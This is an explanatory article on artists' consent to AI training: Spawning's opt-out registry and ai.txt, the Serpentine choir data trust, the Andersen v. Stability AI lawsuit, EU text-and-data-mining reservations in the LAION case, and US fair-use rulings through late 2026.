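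Many publishers did want to refuse, but they used the older file, robots.txt. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* cites research by the Data Provenance Initiative, which studies where training data comes from. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions spread to at least a quarter of the text from the most important websites in AI training collections, and to about 5% of all the text. Most websites already had a robots.txt file, and several large AI companies had said which crawler names to block. Ai.txt offered finer choices, but fewer developers had promised to read it. Spawning said ai.txt was incomplete and should become a standard run by the wider community.

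The website where artists registered their opt-outs was out of service in spring 2026. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects, listed the site as under maintenance and described the registry as "in a transitional state". The latest update recorded in the profile was the launch of a feature called Face Reveal on 14 September 2025. Spawning last changed a dataset on its Hugging Face page in July 2025.

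*Mat Dryhurst*, a biography published by the University of Oxford in 2026, calls Spawning an organisation that "attempted to build a web-scale data permissions protocol for AI" and adds that its tools were influential in policy discussions. The past tense suggests that the founders no longer expect to complete the original plan. The biography doesn't say that the company has closed, and neither Spawning nor its founders appear to have announced a closure. It is unclear whether developers can still query the registry.

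The uncertainty shows a drawback of having one registry. Refusals recorded there are useful only while Spawning, or a successor, keeps the database running and lets developers check it, whereas an artist's robots.txt or ai.txt file stays on the artist's own site whatever happens to Spawning.

### The choirs and the data trust

The registry depended on strangers cooperating, but Herndon and Dryhurst also worked with people they could ask directly. For the exhibition *The Call*, which opened at the Serpentine gallery in London in autumn 2024, they composed a songbook and recorded 15 community choirs around the UK singing it. They designed the music and the recording method to produce good training data. According to *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024), a study of the choirs' attitudes to governing the recordings, researchers from the French music institute IRCAM and engineers from Stability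 AI helped to train the models. Stability AI had earlier trained on LAION-5B without asking anyone for permission.

The singers joined what Serpentine calls a data trust experiment. A data trust manages data on behalf of the people who supplied it, so that they can set terms together. Dryhurst told Bauman (2024), in *Mat Dryhurst on Becoming Infinite*, that Serpentine's team had worked hard to ensure that the choirs owned their voices, and that he and Herndon had to negotiate for permission to use them "just like anyone else would".

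This comes much closer to consent in the ordinary sense, because the choirs knew what the recordings were for before anyone trained a model. It also partly answers Normal Tech's objection, since a choir can bargain as a group instead of each member having to deal with a developer. But if one singer disagrees with the rest, it is difficult to remove a single voice from a recording of the whole choir. The method also relies on choirs being existing groups that somebody can go and meet, while the owners of the pictures in LAION-5B have no such organisation.

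In the same interview, Dryhurst still thought the most likely good outcome was a "universal consent protocol", through which people could share models of themselves or keep their data out of AI. He was now more interested in sharing. He described giving one's work to a public archive as potentially "beautiful and noble", and linked this to his hope for public AI built from material that people had chosen to make available to everyone. He expected Spawning to release Public Diffusion that year. The couple seem instead to have used the model in their art. The file name of the lead picture for ArtReview's *What Is Post-AI Art?* (November 2025) links Public Diffusion to their exhibition *Starmirror* at KW in Berlin.

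By then Dryhurst was talking less about permissions for training data and more about protocols, the rules and systems that shape what other people make. He told ArtReview that the most consequential creative decisions of the previous 15 years had mostly come from people who wouldn't traditionally count as artists. He and Herndon were inviting many such people into their Venice exhibition, *Strange Rules*, which opened in 2026.

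## How does building consent tools differ from suing for copyright infringement?

When Spawning launched, Dryhurst told Input, "We're not looking to build tools for DMCA takedowns and copyright hell." The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, lets copyright owners who find an unauthorised copy online send a notice to the company hosting it. If the host promptly removes the copy (the "takedown"), it generally avoids liability for what its user uploaded.

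Dryhurst doubted that takedowns would work for AI. One likely reason is that a takedown removes one file from one address. LAION-5B contains no pictures to remove, and a trained model has no separate file for each picture it learned from. An illustrator could get every unauthorized copy of a drawing deleted without changing Stable Diffusion. Artists can also use takedowns only to refuse, and Spawning wanted to pass on permissions as well.

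In 2022, cooperation with AI developers looked achievable. Dryhurst said that the developers of some of the most popular AI tools had responded sympathetically, and he was "very optimistic" about getting artists' wishes honoured once Spawning had a verified database of them. Threatening to sue looked less promising. Input reported that much of the training was widely believed to be legal in the US as fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. If so, artists could do little except try to persuade developers.

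### What the artists in *Andersen* allege

In January 2023, a month after Stability AI agreed to honour Spawning's opt-outs, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability, Midjourney and DeviantArt. *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which they brought on behalf of themselves and other US copyright owners whose work went into the models, was the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The artists allege that the companies infringed copyright by copying pictures to train Stable Diffusion or by building products on it. They want damages and a court order restricting what the companies may do.

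In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*, Butterick, one of their lawyers, calls the model "a 21st-century collage tool". The model learns to remove noise from pictures, and he reasons that if it can turn noise back into a training picture, it must be storing a compressed copy, much as an MP3 file stores a song with some detail missing. Every new image would then derive from those copies, whether or not it resembles any of them. He estimates that even $1 per image would come to about $5 billion.

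The argument is too broad. The artists themselves quote Emad Mostaque as saying that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. With 2.3 billion training images, that is less than one byte per image, far too little to store a recognisable copy of each. But the model can still hold copies of some. *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) cites a study that found close reproductions of LAION images at an estimated rate of 1.88%.

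Dryhurst's ArtReview essay appeared the same month and took nearly the opposite view, that collage and automated generation are fundamentally distinct. The lawyers had a practical reason to disagree, since copyright restricts copying but doesn't protect style, and they had to show that something was copied. Dryhurst could say that the old categories didn't fit because he was asking for new rules.

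### Why Ortiz wants opt-in

In July 2023 Ortiz testified before the same Senate subcommittee that heard from Stability's Ben Brooks. She said artists like her had never had a chance "to truly opt our work out", because removing a picture's influence from a trained model is impractical. She wrote that explicit opt-in was "the only way forward", because she thought even a perfect opt-out would put the burden on the wrong people. Owners would have to follow a growing number of companies and every new version of each model, even if they didn't speak the language, weren't online, had disabilities or had little time. The companies had the money to ask first.

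Ortiz said she was not opposed to AI, and her aim was close to Herndon's. Herndon accepted an opt-out as a first step towards opt-in, but Ortiz thought that accepting opt-outs would make the wrong rule normal.

Ortiz also told the senators that "lawsuits may not be enough" and asked Congress to require companies to disclose their training data. She wanted people to have a new right to sue companies that had used their data without consent, with damages set by statute.

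### A search result as evidence

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' claims in October 2023 but let them revise many. He dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because neither had registered their images with the US Copyright Office, according to Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represents Midjourney. Spawning's registry never required copyright registration. Only Andersen's claim that Stability had copied her registered works for training survived.

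The defendants argued that this claim should fail too, because Andersen had not identified which of her works Stability used. Orrick disagreed, since Andersen needed only a plausible claim at this stage. He accepted the results of a search for her name on Have I Been Trained? as support for her belief that her works were in the training data, although the site's founders wanted to stay out of copyright disputes.

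She will need stronger evidence than a search result to win. Stability trained on fewer than half of the pictures listed in LAION-5B, so a search result shows that a picture was available for training but not that the model learned from it.

The lawsuit and Spawning's tools also focus on the same step, downloading images from LAION-5B's links. Spawning wanted developers to check for opt-outs when they downloaded the images, while the artists argue in an amended complaint that the copying itself broke the law.

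In the amended complaint, the artists added seven plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they say helped to train Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Orrick found their revised claim that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies plausible. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) records that the artists relied partly on Mostaque's remark that the two-gigabyte file could "recreate" the images. A judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the model contains copies.

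The case now includes copyright claims against all four companies. Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, a US trademark law, for using artists' names commercially and profiting from imitations of their work. These trademark claims are closer to Dryhurst's original worry about living artists with a recognisable style than the copyright claims are.

The case has moved slowly. Judge Orrick was due to hear arguments in November 2026 on class certification, which decides whether the artists may represent everyone else in the proposed class, and on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial. He first moved the hearing to February 2027 at Andersen's request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). In September 2026 he granted the artists another extension over Stability's opposition. The hearing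 is now on 29 September 2027, and there is no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant any more delays.

### The two routes compared

| | Spawning's opt-outs | *Andersen v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The owner refuses, then each developer chooses whether to comply | A court, in a case that a few artists and their lawyers run for a whole class |
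| Past training | Existing models stay as they are | The claims concern existing models |
| Payment | None | Damages if the artists win, or money from a settlement |
| Coercive force | None, unless a law gives the refusal effect | The court can order companies to produce evidence, pay or stop |
| Speed | Three months from Spawning's launch to Stability's agreement | More than four and a half years from filing to the summary judgment hearing |
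| Cost to artists | Free, apart from their time | Expensive, though class-action lawyers usually work for a share of any award |

A lawsuit can force a company to reveal what it trained on, whereas artists had to take Stability's word that it had left their pictures out of Stable Diffusion 3. In a case brought by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., Midjourney must copy all the images and video used to train five versions of its model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge approved this arrangement in September 2026. Illustrators still can't search that data for their own work.

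Class actions also treat silence as agreement. If a court certifies a damages class, everyone who fits the definition belongs to it unless they opt out, even if they have never heard of the case. Opting out has risks. After some authors left a settlement with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and sued separately, the company argued that a three-year time limit barred their amended claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. Ortiz's objection to opt-outs applies less strongly to class actions, because silent class members stand to receive money, whereas artists who say nothing to a developer just have their work used.

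Registering a refusal doesn't waive an artist's right to sue, but the time limit for filing a lawsuit makes it risky to wait and see whether developers cooperate.

### When an opt-out has legal force in Europe

In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research, even if the owner objects. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the owner has reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. A company that copies a work despite a valid reservation cannot rely on Article 4 and needs a licence or another exception.

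Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with copyright holders' reservations of rights. Files such as ai.txt could therefore have legal effect even if developers never promised to read them, as long as courts accept the files as valid reservations.

A case against LAION has tested these rules. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sold pictures through a stock-photo agency whose website banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of one of his photographs to check whether it matched its caption, and Kneschke sued over the download.

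The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exception. According to the translation in Pesch (2025), *The case of LAION*, it held that creating a dataset to give away free was non-commercial, whatever companies later did with it. Law360 reported that the judges also suggested the agency's ban, though written in ordinary language, might count as machine-readable, since software can now interpret ordinary sentences. That reading would have helped owners against commercial developers.

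Kneschke lost again on appeal in December 2025. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that both exceptions protected LAION, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The court was not persuaded that machines could have read the agency's ban in 2021, so the ban was not a valid reservation. heise's *AI Training* explains that owners cannot reserve their rights against research use at all. Even a machine-readable ai.txt file would therefore not have kept Kneschke's photograph out of LAION's dataset.

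Spawning nevertheless welcomed the first Hamburg ruling, because the judges had separated making a dataset from training a model on it. Spawning argued that developers should have to honour refusals at the time of training. A developer may download the pictures months or years after someone lists them in a dataset, and by then the owner may have changed their mind or signed a licensing deal. It is also only clear at that point whether the use is research or commerce. Spawning acknowledged that the court had neither discussed how to enforce Article 4 nor proposed checks at training.

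The practical argument is good, because otherwise companies could use a research dataset to train commercial models on pictures whose owners had refused. The law at least partly supports it. A company that downloads pictures from LAION's links makes its own new copies, and can't rely on LAION's research exception if its purpose is commercial. The law is less clear about a company that downloaded the pictures before the owner refused and later trains another model on them.

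Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that Kneschke's lawyer denied that comparing one picture with one caption was data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. Within a week, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges were poised to refer the case to the EU's top court. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) says their decision is due on 17 December 2026. It may be a referral rather than a final judgment.

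Courts elsewhere have set different standards for a valid reservation of rights. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that an Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, while a Danish court accepted a ban in a publicly accessible web policy. Neither case involved AI training. Spawning's registry raises a further difficulty because it stores refusals in a separate database, which developers have to know about and be able to query.

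Whether Article 4 covers training at all is also disputed. In November 2025 a Munich court held that it covers copying works to prepare training data but not copying them during training, according to Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database. On that reading, developers may need a licence for training even from owners who never opted out. A year later Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's top court, took a view more favourable to developers in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he considered the question hypothetical in that case but analysed it anyway. According to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026), his conclusion leaves most training lawful. His opinion doesn't bind the court, but if the judges follow it, a valid reservation will be European owners' main legal way to refuse commercial training.

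### Why fair use leaves no obvious place for an opt-out

US law has no equivalent of Article 4. If a court decides that training is fair use, the developer needs no permission, and honouring an opt-out is voluntary. If the court decides that it isn't, the developer needed permission from every owner, including those who said nothing, which is close to the opt-in rule that Ortiz wants. A court might still give some weight to an ignored opt-out, but US law has not established a general duty to honour one.

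American judges have disagreed on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. In February 2025, one ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to train an AI research tool. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first US decision on the question. Other judges later ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* identifies the central issue as whether models help to create new expression or substitute for the works they learned from. Image generators could fare worse than language models on that test, because customers can ask for a picture in a living illustrator's style instead of hiring the illustrator.

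In October 2026 Stability argued fair use in a newer suit, which EVOX Productions brought over about 104,000 car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) shows that EVOX also sued Hugging Face. Working with Spawning had therefore not kept Stability or Hugging Face, the two partners Spawning named in 2024, from being sued.

### What other lawsuits had won by late 2026

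Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over how it had obtained their books. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, according to BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He refused to delay the trial, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* (2025) reported, and the company, which could have lost billions, then settled. In Germany, the music collecting society GEMA, which licenses songs for their writers, won against OpenAI in 2025 and against the music generator Suno in 2026. The judges in the Suno case found infringement in both the training and the generated songs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). In Britain, the High Court mostly sided with Stability against the photo agency Getty Images in November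 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *UK court mostly sides with Stability AI in AI copyright lawsuit* (2025). Part of Getty's case failed because the alleged copying had taken place outside the UK.
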